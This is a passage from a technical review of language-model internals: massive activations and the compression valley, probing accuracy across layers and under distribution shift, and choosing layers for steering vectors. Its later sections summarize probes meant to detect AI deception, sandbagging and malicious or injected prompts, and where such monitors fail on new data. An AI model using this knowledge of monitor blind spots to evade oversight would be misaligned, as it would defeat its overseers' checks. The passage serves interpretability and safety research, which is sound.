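A theorem explains why the two go together. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is the most that any single direction can capture. The direction of the first state captures all of M, plus whatever part of the other states happens to lie along it. If that part is αR, with α between 0 and 1, then

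σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Dividing by the total, M + R, and writing c for the ratio M/R gives a minimum for the first direction's share:

p₁ ≥ p = (c + α) / (c + 1)

Entropy is highest when the remaining share, 1 − p, spreads evenly over the other r − 1 directions. Therefore

H(X) ≤ −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) · log₂(r − 1)

Suppose a prompt has 101 tokens. The hidden states of the last 100 have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other, so they are as spread out as they can be. The first token's state is perpendicular to all of them and 100 times as long. Then M = 10,000, R = 100, c = 100 and α = 0, so p = 100/101, or about 0.99. The first two terms of the bound come to 0.080 bits and the third to 0.066 bits, so the entropy is at most 0.146 bits, and in this example it equals that bound.

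The whole prompt of 101 tokens has an entropy of 0.146 bits out of a possible 6.66, so the measure indicates almost total compression. Without the first token, however, the other 100 have an entropy of 6.64 bits, the highest possible for 100 tokens. If those 100 all pointed in one direction instead, the entropy of the whole prompt would only fall to 0.080 bits. Once a massive activation is present, prompt entropy depends very little on how the other tokens' representations are arranged.

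The theorem shows that a massive activation is enough to produce a valley. To test whether it causes the valley in real models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed it. In Llama 3 8B, they deleted only what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the valley disappeared. The results were similar in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. Pythia builds up its massive activation in several stages. Removing one stage restored part of the entropy, and removing all of them eliminated the compression.

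The paper does not test whether the valley makes the middle layers more useful. The main text and appendix report probing accuracy and embedding scores only for unmodified models. If the scores had held up after the ablation, the valley would be a side effect with no role in producing good features. A drop would have been harder to interpret, because the ablation also changes how the model uses attention.

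*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in models including Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, a few early layers write the extreme values into the residual stream and a few late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values. The massive activation therefore appears only in the layers between these two groups. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the hidden state with the massive activation keeps nearly the same direction and size across layers and inputs from different tasks, so the direction that dominates the valley carries very little information about the prompt.

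Transformers don't have to develop one either. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) examines a version of Pythia 410M with gated attention, in which a learned gate can reduce what attention adds to the hidden states. The largest value in its hidden states was 378, compared with 17,536 in the standard version.

### Are the other tokens compressed too?

The obvious test is to leave the first token out of the matrix and measure again. No study from 2026 appears to report this test for the compression valley. The closest control is in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026), which kept the first token but reduced the influence of length.

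Eliasof measured effective rank, which converts entropy into a number of equally used directions, in 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. He first subtracted the average hidden state from each token's hidden state. Effective rank was lowest somewhere between the first and last layers in 99.97% of nearly 20,000 combinations of prompt and model. When he also scaled each token's state to length 1 after the subtraction, this was true in 91.3% of cases.

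The order of the two steps weakens this as evidence that the other tokens are compressed as well. If the first of the 101 tokens from before has a state 1,000 times as long as the others, a ratio that real models reach, the average extends about 9.9 units in the first token's direction. Subtracting the average gives each of the other tokens a shared component of −9.9 in that direction, far larger than its own length of 1. Any two of these tokens were perpendicular to begin with, but after scaling they have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A massive activation can therefore produce a valley that remains after the control.

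The Llama 3 8B ablation suggests that little of the valley would remain if the first token were left out of the measurement, because entropy no longer collapsed once that token had an ordinary size. But the ablation also changed the model's later computations, so it is not equivalent to leaving the token out.

Other results from Eliasof also suggest that the compression depends little on the content of the prompt. The layer with the lowest effective rank stayed the same when he shortened the instructions, reordered the answer options or replaced the correct answer. At that stage, the feed-forward parts lowered effective rank and attention raised it in all six combinations of model and benchmark. This fits the finding that a feed-forward part creates the massive activation.

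The low-entropy layers still hold details that later layers use. When Eliasof kept only the strongest quarter of the directions in these layers, accuracy at choosing the answer label fell by 7.2 percentage points. Eliasof also copied the hidden states of a replacement answer option from one run into a run with the original option. The replacement became the model's top choice in about a tenth of cases.

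*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) shows that the drop in entropy in the middle layers is only loosely connected with a real limit on capacity. Entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers of the standard model, but not in a model built with narrower middle layers, which have fewer coordinates.

### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use massive activations to divide a model's depth into three phases. In the first, up to about 20% depth, attention is broad and each token receives information from many others. In some models, this phase is only one layer.

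The second phase, from about 20% to 85%, begins when the massive activation appears. Many attention heads, the units that run in parallel in a layer's attention part, direct most of their attention to the first token. Researchers call this an attention sink. The first token contributes almost nothing to the result, so these heads leave the other tokens nearly unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compare this to a switch that turns off mixing between tokens, which could stop them from becoming too similar. In the Llama 3 8B ablation, the share of heads with an attention sink fell from at least 85% to zero.

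In the last phase, the other tokens' states grow closer in length to the first token's state, and entropy rises again. Many heads now attend to a single nearby position, such as the previous token, and the model refines its prediction token by token.

The three phases are meant to explain why studies disagree about the best layer. The researchers measured how ready each layer is to generate text with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding step to intermediate hidden states. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, fell from more than 10,000 in early layers to between 10 and 25 at the final layer. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40% to 60% depth and then rose.

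Linear probes gave a different curve, with accuracy on the same multiple-choice questions and a sentiment task peaking between 25% and 75% depth and then declining. Scores on 32 embedding tasks also peaked in this range, where they were 10% to 20% higher than in early and late layers.

The proposed explanation is that a classifier needs only a few features of the whole text, which are easier to read when they occupy few directions. Generation also needs details about particular tokens, and the late layers restore those. The tuned lens, a variant of the logit lens with a trained adapter for each layer, gave similar curves for multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the logit lens did not put middle layers at much of a disadvantage there by requiring their states to be in output format already.

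The two kinds of task do seem to differ, but it is doubtful that compression explains the difference. The compression phase covers about two thirds of the network, so almost any peak near the middle would fall inside it. The direction that dominates those layers is nearly the same for every input, so it cannot be one of the features a classifier needs. Specialization in the last layers could also explain the decline without compression.

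In Evo, a model of DNA sequences, good embeddings come before the compression. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) takes embeddings from layer 10. A massive activation appears and compression begins at layer 11.

### Wording and meaning in the valley

If the valley removed wording and kept meaning, wording should become harder to read there and meaning easier. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this in versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and in two embedding models.

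They first trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the input token from its hidden state. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle, and somewhat higher again in the later layers. So exact wording is harder to recover from the middle layers, at least with a linear probe.

The test of meaning used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the original but meant something else. A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. With averaged token states, the pass rate often fell in the middle layers and recovered in the upper ones. On MTEB, scores for classification, retrieval and judging similarity also fell or stopped improving at an intermediate depth, but scores for clustering and reranking did not.

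The weak region lay at about 40% to 60% depth, where entropy was lowest or had just begun to recover. A similar dip appeared in an embedding model whose entropy stays roughly constant with depth, so the dip does not require low entropy. For all the models, the best MTEB scores usually came from one of the last few layers. The two earlier studies, which used mostly different models, found peaks at mid-depth instead. No experiment has yet explained the disagreement.

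Eliasof found a similar delay within individual models. In Qwen2.5-7B, effective rank was lowest at about 11% depth, but the readout of correct answers was most accurate at about 74% depth. In the other two models with such readouts, accuracy also peaked well after the low point in effective rank.

### The rise in intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) associate abstract content with expansion in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a cloud of hidden states locally. Points along a wire that bends through a room have an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire identifies each point.

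One can estimate the dimension of a cloud of points by comparing the distances from each point to its neighbours. In an evenly filled d-dimensional cloud, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows as r to the power d, so the distance must grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/d to include twice as many neighbours. That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues compared the distances from each point to its k-th and 2k-th neighbours, and found the value of d that best fits the ratios.

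The study used five models, including Llama 3 8B and Pythia 6.9B, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per hidden state. The inputs were 20-token passages from three collections of text. Only the last token's state from each passage was kept, and dimension was estimated for clouds of 10,000 such states. The estimated dimension was in the tens at most, far below 4,096. In four of the models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words in the text removed the peak. In Pythia, the peak grew during training, so it depends on something the model learns about language.

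*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar rise and fall in six smaller models. The highest value was between 19 and 22 in all of them, although the width of their hidden states varied from 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

Cheng and colleagues then trained small neural networks as probes. As intrinsic dimension rose, the probes got worse at identifying how many tokens a sentence had and whether it contained particular words. Other probes were trained to recognize sentences with two adjacent words swapped, an out-of-place word, or two clauses in the wrong order. These generally reached or came close to their top accuracy during the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for sentiment and toxicity also levelled off there.

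Accuracy mostly stayed high after the peak, so abstract content first becomes readable at the peak and stays readable in later layers. The readability of individual words tended to recover. Across models and texts, next-token prediction also tended to be better when the peak came earlier (a rank correlation of 0.65 between how late the peak began and how poorly the model predicted).

### How one layer can be both compressed and expanded

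The two measures describe different sets of points. Prompt entropy compares all the tokens of one prompt, including the first. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of prompts, so their points did not include the first token's state. If we made that state a thousand times longer in the data, prompt entropy would collapse, but their estimate would not change.

Matrix-based entropy and intrinsic dimension would differ even on the same points. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates each point. But they extend equally in two directions, so their matrix-based entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two directions. Entropy measures overall spread along straight lines and gives long vectors more weight. Intrinsic dimension measures local variation, and uniform rescaling does not change it.

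Llama 3 8B appears in both studies and shows how the different senses of "compressed" and "abstract" combine in one stretch of a model.

| Sense | Roughly layers 7 to 20 of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| The state holds fewer bits about the prompt | No, if different prompts always give different states |
| The tokens of a prompt occupy few directions | Yes, because of the massive activation on the first token |
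| Prompts vary along fewer dimensions | No, they vary along more |
| Surface detail is harder to read | Yes, for sentence length and for which words occur |
| Syntax and meaning are readable | Yes, and they remain so in later layers |

The loss of readable surface detail and the arrival of abstract content seem linked, since both accompany the rise in intrinsic dimension. In OPT, that rise came in much later layers, as did the main drop in how readable sentence length was and the peak in syntactic and semantic accuracy. Low prompt entropy overlaps with these two changes mainly because it covers most of the network. In Llama 3 8B, it begins in the first layers, well before the abstract content is fully readable.

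Rizwan and colleagues' results limit this conclusion. In the models they tested, meaning had little influence on the distances between sentence representations at the depths where wording was hardest to read. A probe can find a property along one direction even when distances mostly reflect other properties. That could reconcile only part of their results with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Rizwan and colleagues' linear classifiers also did worse at mid-depth.

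An operator should therefore not steer at the layer with the lowest entropy on the assumption that it holds the most abstract state. The rise in intrinsic dimension is a better sign of where abstract content becomes available. But this rise is no reason to prefer the middle layers to later ones, where most of the same content is still readable.

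## Reading hidden states under distribution shift

A probe may read a property at one layer on familiar inputs but fail to read it there when the inputs change. To find out where this happens, researchers train a probe on each layer and test it on shifted data. Some train new probes on the shifted data, which shows whether a layer still holds the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Others train probes only on familiar data and apply them unchanged. Steering resembles the second method, because an operator builds a vector from available inputs and then applies it to unseen ones.

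### The tunnel effect in image classifiers

The idea that late layers generalize poorly comes largely from work on image classifiers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of image classifier, then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the class. One classifier was a 19-layer VGG, an older type of image network, trained on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 data set. By layer 7, the probes had reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The researchers call the remaining layers the tunnel.

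The tunnel adds little accuracy but compresses the hidden states heavily. Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by numerical rank, roughly the number of directions in which the hidden states of different images vary noticeably. In the VGG, the rank fell over the course of the tunnel to about the number of classes. The hidden states of images in the same class moved closer together, and the centres of the classes moved apart.

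They then kept the networks fixed and trained new probes to distinguish ten classes the networks had never seen, from another data set, CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank. This makes sense because a network trained only to separate cats from trucks can represent tulips and roses almost identically without becoming less accurate at its own task. A new probe then has little information for telling the flowers apart.

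The tunnel can start well past the middle of the network. In a 34-layer ResNet, a network with residual connections, it began at layer 20 for ten classes and at layer 29 for a hundred.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, showed how much the effect depends on the training data. They trained 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes, and tested each network on eight unfamiliar data sets. For each data set, they found the layer with the best accuracy and calculated what share of that accuracy remained at the last hidden layer. If the best layer scores 80% and the last one 60%, the network has retained 75%. Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel. Another 13 had medium tunnels, 8 had weak ones, and the other 4 had none, meaning they retained at least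 95%.

The number of training classes had the largest influence on the share retained. Augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images) had the second largest, raising the average share from 64% to 78%. Higher resolution also helped. In one 17-layer network, the decline began at layer 9 with images 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide. Excess parameters, the original study's explanation, mattered much less.

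All 64 networks learned at most 100 classes, so the count of 39 is better evidence about small training sets than about networks in general use. Harun and colleagues also examined popular networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and only one, ResNet-50, had a tunnel. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens and train on very varied text, so they are probably more like the networks with weak tunnels or none.

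These studies mostly observe that compression and poor generalization occur together. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski et al., 2025) came closer to a causal test by raising the softmax temperature, a number that divides the scores going into the softmax, during training. High temperatures produced more compressed networks. In a ResNet-50 trained on 100 classes, the rank of the output scores fell from 99 to 27, and the final layer's accuracy on unfamiliar data went from 5% below the best layer's to 50% below.

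However, rank cannot be the whole explanation. In a smaller ResNet trained on ten classes, the loss rose from 10% to 34% even though the rank of the output scores was 9 at both temperatures. Temperature affects all of training, so it may also harm late layers in other ways.

### Choosing a layer for shifted images

The tunnel experiments use new classes, whereas a safety intervention usually has to recognize the same property in a new setting. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, studied the second kind of shift on nine data sets without changing the networks. They trained probes either on labelled examples of the shifted data (few-shot) or only on unshifted data (zero-shot).

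The table shows few-shot results with plentiful shifted data. Each number is the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from using the best earlier layer instead of the last hidden layer. A vision transformer is an image network built on the same design as a language model.

| Shifted data | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured handwritten digits (CMNIST) | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| Corrupted images, 10 classes | +6.3 | +1.3 |
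| Corrupted images, 100 classes | +1.6 | −0.2 |

The zero-shot gains were sometimes larger. Uselis and Oh tested the probes on CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are a rare group, and scored them by their accuracy on the group they handled worst. For a ResNet, this accuracy was 56% at the last hidden layer and 82% at the best earlier one. On Waterbirds, another data set with rare groups, it rose from 79% to 87%. Gains on ImageNet photographs and drawings in unusual styles were only about 0.3 to 2 points.

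Even in the zero-shot design, Uselis and Oh chose the best layer by its accuracy on shifted validation data. An operator has no such data for a shift that nobody has foreseen, and choosing a middle layer by default is a poor substitute. With the network divided into eight layers, the fifth was best for CelebA, but on Waterbirds, moving from the eighth layer to the seventh gave nearly all of the gain.

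To explain the gains, Uselis and Oh measured how much hidden states differed between training and test images. For each group, they divided the average squared distance between training and test images by the average among the training images alone. Their sensitivity score is how far this ratio is from 1, so a ratio of 1.3 gives a score of 0.3. In CelebA and a related data set, rare groups had much lower scores at intermediate layers than at the last one. A probe on an intermediate layer would then be tested on states more like those it was trained on.

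The last layer does better when the task is to detect the shift itself. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested whether image models can flag pictures from outside their usual range. For most models, the final layer was the best single layer. However, the comparison favoured the final layer, because they applied each model's own output step to the intermediate layers instead of training a probe for each layer.

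Averaging the scores of several layers worked better still. One detector used a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and was set to accept 95% of familiar images. It wrongly accepted 46% of unfamiliar images when it used only the final layer's score, but 29% when it averaged scores from several layers. The intermediate layers therefore held information about the shift that the final layer's score did not capture.

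### Depth and position within a layer

Most studies probe only the residual stream at the end of each transformer layer, although a layer contains several places to attach a probe. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) evaluated more than 144,000 probes at eight positions per layer, including the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, the steps inside the feed-forward part, and the rescaling steps before each part.

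The vision experiments covered 15 models and 18 data sets, for a total of 270 combinations. In 65% of these, the best position was inside the feed-forward part, just after its non-linear function. The residual stream at the end of a layer was best in only 6%. The feed-forward position usually has more coordinates than the residual stream, which gives a linear probe more inputs and may explain some of its advantage.

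They also trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them unchanged to blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted copies. As the corruption became more severe, the best depth moved earlier and its gain over the final residual stream grew. This is the clearest evidence from the image results that the size of a shift affects which depth is best for probing. As in the earlier studies, though, they identified the best depth only after the fact.

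In the language experiments, Odonnat and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same task, without a deliberate distribution shift, so the results don't measure robustness to one. They used 24 text classification tasks and nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the end improved accuracy by only half a percentage point on average, and in one model it reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. At the same depth, reading the rescaled state that enters the feed-forward part improved accuracy by 2.4 points.

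That rescaling step adds no information about the text, since the model computes it from the residual stream alone. It seems to make the existing information easier for a linear probe to use. So even a clear peak in probe accuracy at 60% depth would not mean that the residual stream, where operators usually steer, holds the most useful information at that depth.

### Compression as the suspected cause

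In image classifiers, a layer before the last often gives the best readout on shifted data, and the usual explanation is that this layer is less compressed. The argument for steering language models at their middle layers relies on the opposite explanation, that these layers generalize because they are more compressed.

The two explanations partly reflect different measurements. Numerical rank compares the states of many images, whereas the compression valley in language models appears when comparing the tokens of a single prompt. Intrinsic dimension across prompts is a closer counterpart to numerical rank, and Cheng and colleagues found that it peaks in the middle layers of most of the language models they studied. By that measure, middle layers are the least compressed in both kinds of network. Where they do better under shift, it would then be because they keep differences between inputs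 that later layers reduce.

A third kind of compression concerns a single hidden state. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how much of a state's squared length lies in its largest coordinates:

top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of squares of all coordinates)

If a hidden state has ten coordinates that are all 1, the largest 10% is one coordinate, which contributes 10% of the sum of squares. If that coordinate is 3 and the other nine are 1, it contributes 9 of 18, or 50%. Jin and colleagues call such a concentrated state sparse.

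Harder inputs gave sparser hidden states at the last layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, this happened with harder maths problems. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, sparsity rose when Jin and colleagues added wrong answer options to multiple-choice questions, and when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. The pattern holds on average, but individual examples varied a lot. In a separate test, when they lengthened the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the middle layers hardly changed while the last layers diverged sharply.

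They attribute the effect to familiarity. In a small transformer trained on artificial facts, hidden states first became more concentrated during training. The states later spread out again for patterns the model had mastered but stayed comparatively sparse for unfamiliar combinations.

This fits the idea that middle layers are more stable under shift, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on one distribution still works on another. Stable top-k energy does not guarantee that it will, because shuffling the coordinates of every state would leave the energy unchanged but make any existing probe useless.

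### Probes for truth, deception and harmful intent

Studies of safety probes usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random example with the property it detects higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

On familiar data, these scores vary little with depth. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes for various kinds of harmful content had a mean AUROC of about 0.97, and only layer 2 was clearly worse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports similarly flat results for three model families, but in Qwen2.5 the middle layers did worst. Standard probes, which project the state onto a direction, failed there. A score based on angles stayed above 0.95 throughout, so the middle layers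 still contained the information needed to detect harmful intent.

Differences between depths become clearer when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

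A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belong together would fail in this way. It would give high scores to both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, against about 10% for a general direction that works for statements with and without negation. The two explained about the same amount at layer 12, and the general direction dominated by the middle of the model.

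This is good evidence against using early layers, and it shows how a vector's effect could reverse on new inputs. It does not favour middle layers over later ones, because probes from the late layers increasingly agreed with one another. The right depth also depended on the type of statement. The correctness of an equation became readable at much later layers than the truth of a simple fact, so a layer that works for facts can be too early for equations.

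Probes on middle layers do at most slightly better than probes on the last layer. *Rift* (2026) trained a deception probe on lies about geography and tested it on lies about science in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The AUROC was 1.000 at intermediate depths and lowest at the last layer, at 0.965. The honest and deceptive answers followed fixed templates, so the probe may have learned the templates rather than deception. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) transferred probes for harmful behaviour between models with different fine-tuning. Transfer was best at layers 32 to 48, before the last layers, though this is a different kind of shift because the model changed between training and testing.

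*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is probably the most demanding test of depth. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts on 18 data sets, some containing direct requests for harmful help and others hiding instructions in emails or in the output of software tools. Fomin held out one data set at a time and tested on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same data sets and 0.912 when they did not. Probes on layer 27 correctly classified 82.3% of prompts from held-out data sets, compared with 81.8% for probes on the final layer.

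No single layer was best for every data set, and the choice of token affected accuracy far more than that half-point difference. On one set of harmful requests, reading the last token of the user's message gave 43% accuracy, and reading the last token before the model's reply gave 65%. On a set of attacks hidden in emails, the user's last token gave 71%, and the last token before the reply gave 29%.

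Later work on malicious prompts also reads from the second half of the model. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated Fomin's comparison of layers on its own data and used the final layer of the same model. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) used layers at about two-thirds depth in three models, on the grounds that the distinction is easiest to read there.

### Failures at the best layer

A probe may not transfer to new kinds of data even when its layer is well chosen. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B and chose layer 33 of 80 because probes there transferred best between five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic and ethics. The same probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds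 of data together did well on each, so the layer did contain a direction that worked for all of them, but training on one kind of truth was not enough to find it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked more closely at this kind of failure in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They used layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the layer that Ying and colleagues had found to transfer best in that model. A probe trained on role-played deception had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. New probes trained on each of these data sets reached 0.87 to 0.95.

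The information was therefore present at that layer, but the original probe relied on the wrong directions. Yoo and Skapars restricted the probe to an average of 8 to 15 directions, which they picked using labelled examples from the new data. It then scored 0.929 on the harder of the two insider-trading tests and 0.832 on sandbagging. Without such examples, they had a language model judge from descriptions which directions were general. This raised the original probe's insider-trading score to 0.881 but its sandbagging score only to 0.662.

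Probes for harmful requests make similar mistakes. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes on the last layer looked nearly perfect on familiar data but failed on new data sets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that such probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It also found that a decision threshold chosen on one data set did not suit another. AUROC does not reflect this threshold problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

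Model size may matter more than layer depth. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on role-played lies, where the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.706. They note that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had reached 0.964 on the same test with a 70-billion-parameter model. The two probes also differed in other ways, but the gap is much larger than most differences between middle and late layers.

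### From reading to steering

Results from reading hidden states are more useful for ruling out a steering vector than for recommending one. A "truth" vector computed at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B would probably largely represent whether a city and a country belong together. A reliable truth probe at layer 16 would remove that objection, but it would not show that later layers respond to a change along the probe's direction.

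Bajwa and Poesio tested reading and steering with the same directions. They made one deception vector by subtracting average states, the usual method for steering, and took another from the weights of a logistic regression, a common linear classifier. Both directions had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar, a set of scenarios the probes had not been trained on. They then added each kind of vector to honest transcripts over several layers and asked the model whether the assistant was being deceptive. The difference of averages made the model slightly more likely to say yes, as intended, but the logistic regression vector made it slightly less likely.

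Both effects were less than a tenth of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, so this one reversal may not mean much. But a good probe can make a poor steering vector for a simple reason. Suppose harmful content adds 1 to the first coordinate of a hidden state, while formality adds n to both coordinates. A harmless text then has the state (n, n) and a harmful one has (1 + n, n).

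Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 0 for every harmless text and 1 for every harmful one, so this probe is perfect at any level of formality. Its direction is (1, −1). Adding half of that direction to the harmless state (3, 3) gives (3.5, 2.5), the state of a harmful text with a formality of 2.5, so steering has changed the formality as well as the harmfulness.

If the harmful and harmless examples are equally formal on average, the difference between their averages is (1, 0). Adding it to (3, 3) gives (4, 3), which changes only the harmfulness. However, (1, 0) is an unreliable probe. It scores a harmless text with a formality of 3 at 3, but a harmful text with a formality of 1 at only 2.

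Changing what a model recognizes can also leave its behaviour almost unchanged. Bajwa and Poesio built a vector for high-stakes situations, such as a dam about to fail, and tested it on ordinary conversations from another data set. At the highest strength, it raised the model's own assessment of the stakes by 1.34 times the normal gap between low- and high-stakes conversations. Another language model rated the stakes in the replies from 1 to 10, and the average rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For two of the three behaviours, steering worked best at layers well before the one where reading worked best.

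Ying and colleagues compared a general truth direction with directions specific to one kind of truth. The specific directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. The general direction, which worked better as a probe across domains, slightly reduced this confidence. They suggest the model may encode the general direction without using it to produce true answers.

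## Where steering works best, and why

Steering in the middle layers goes back to two early lines of work. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, which treats high-level properties such as honesty as directions in a model's hidden states that an operator can read or change. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) credits that work with the idea that middle layers are a good compromise, because their states are already informative and changes to them still affect the output. Contrastive activation addition, an averaging method from Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky), then made it easy to build a steering vector for any layer.

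Many researchers still choose a layer without trying the others. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual shortcuts, which include choosing by probe accuracy, choosing by how well a layer separates positive from negative examples, and taking the middle third of the network. Layer sweeps, in which researchers steer at each layer in turn and measure the effect, show how well these shortcuts work.

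### A sweep of four chat models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each test question had two possible answers, one of which displayed the behaviour. Raj measured the probability that the model gave to that answer out of the two.

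Raj first steered at every layer with α = 1 and α = −1 and found the layer where the two results differed most. Raj then tested nine values of α from −2 to 2 on the nine layers centred on that one, and selected the layer with the largest sum of its maximum increase and maximum decrease in the behaviour.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11 to 13 | 35% to 42% |
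| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 to 16 | 39% to 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13 to 15 | 42% to 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17 to 19 | 63% to 70% |

The best layer depended more on the model than on the behaviour. Layer 13 was best in 15 of the 21 combinations of a behaviour and a 32-layer model, while Qwen's best layers were all 17 or higher. An operator who always steered at 50% depth would be close to the best layer in the three 32-layer models but three to five layers too early in Qwen.

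The effects were moderate but reliable. After Raj had also chosen α for each behaviour, steering moved the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 0.124 on new questions of the same kind. Random vectors of the same length moved it by about 0.001, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

### The same coefficient at different depths

A sweep that uses the same α everywhere does not apply the same amount of steering everywhere. Both the steering vector and the hidden states have different lengths at different layers. Raj therefore also reports the relative perturbation strength, written η:

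η = |α| · (length of the steering vector) / (typical length of the hidden states at that layer)

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how much the difference can matter.

| Depth | Hidden-state length | Vector length | η at α = 1 | α needed for η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 2 |
| 45% | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 10% | 2 |

Even if every layer in this model responded identically to a change of the same relative size, a sweep with α = 1 would still peak at 45% depth, because the vector is two and a half times as strong there.

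The "typical length" should exclude the first token, because its massive activation can make its state a thousand times as long as the others. In a 101-token prompt, including a state that long would raise the average length about elevenfold and make the same steering vector look about eleven times weaker.

In one comparison, Raj kept relative strength equal (η = 20%) at seven depths from 25% to 75% and measured how much a vector for one behaviour changed each of the other six. The average change was 0.036 at 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Unequal strength does not explain this peak. The peak is also narrow, since 42% is layer 13 in a 32-layer model and the nearest depths tested are only about three layers away on either side. A practical drawback is that steering had the largest unintended effects on other behaviours at the same depth where it was most powerful.

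### What a strong effect costs

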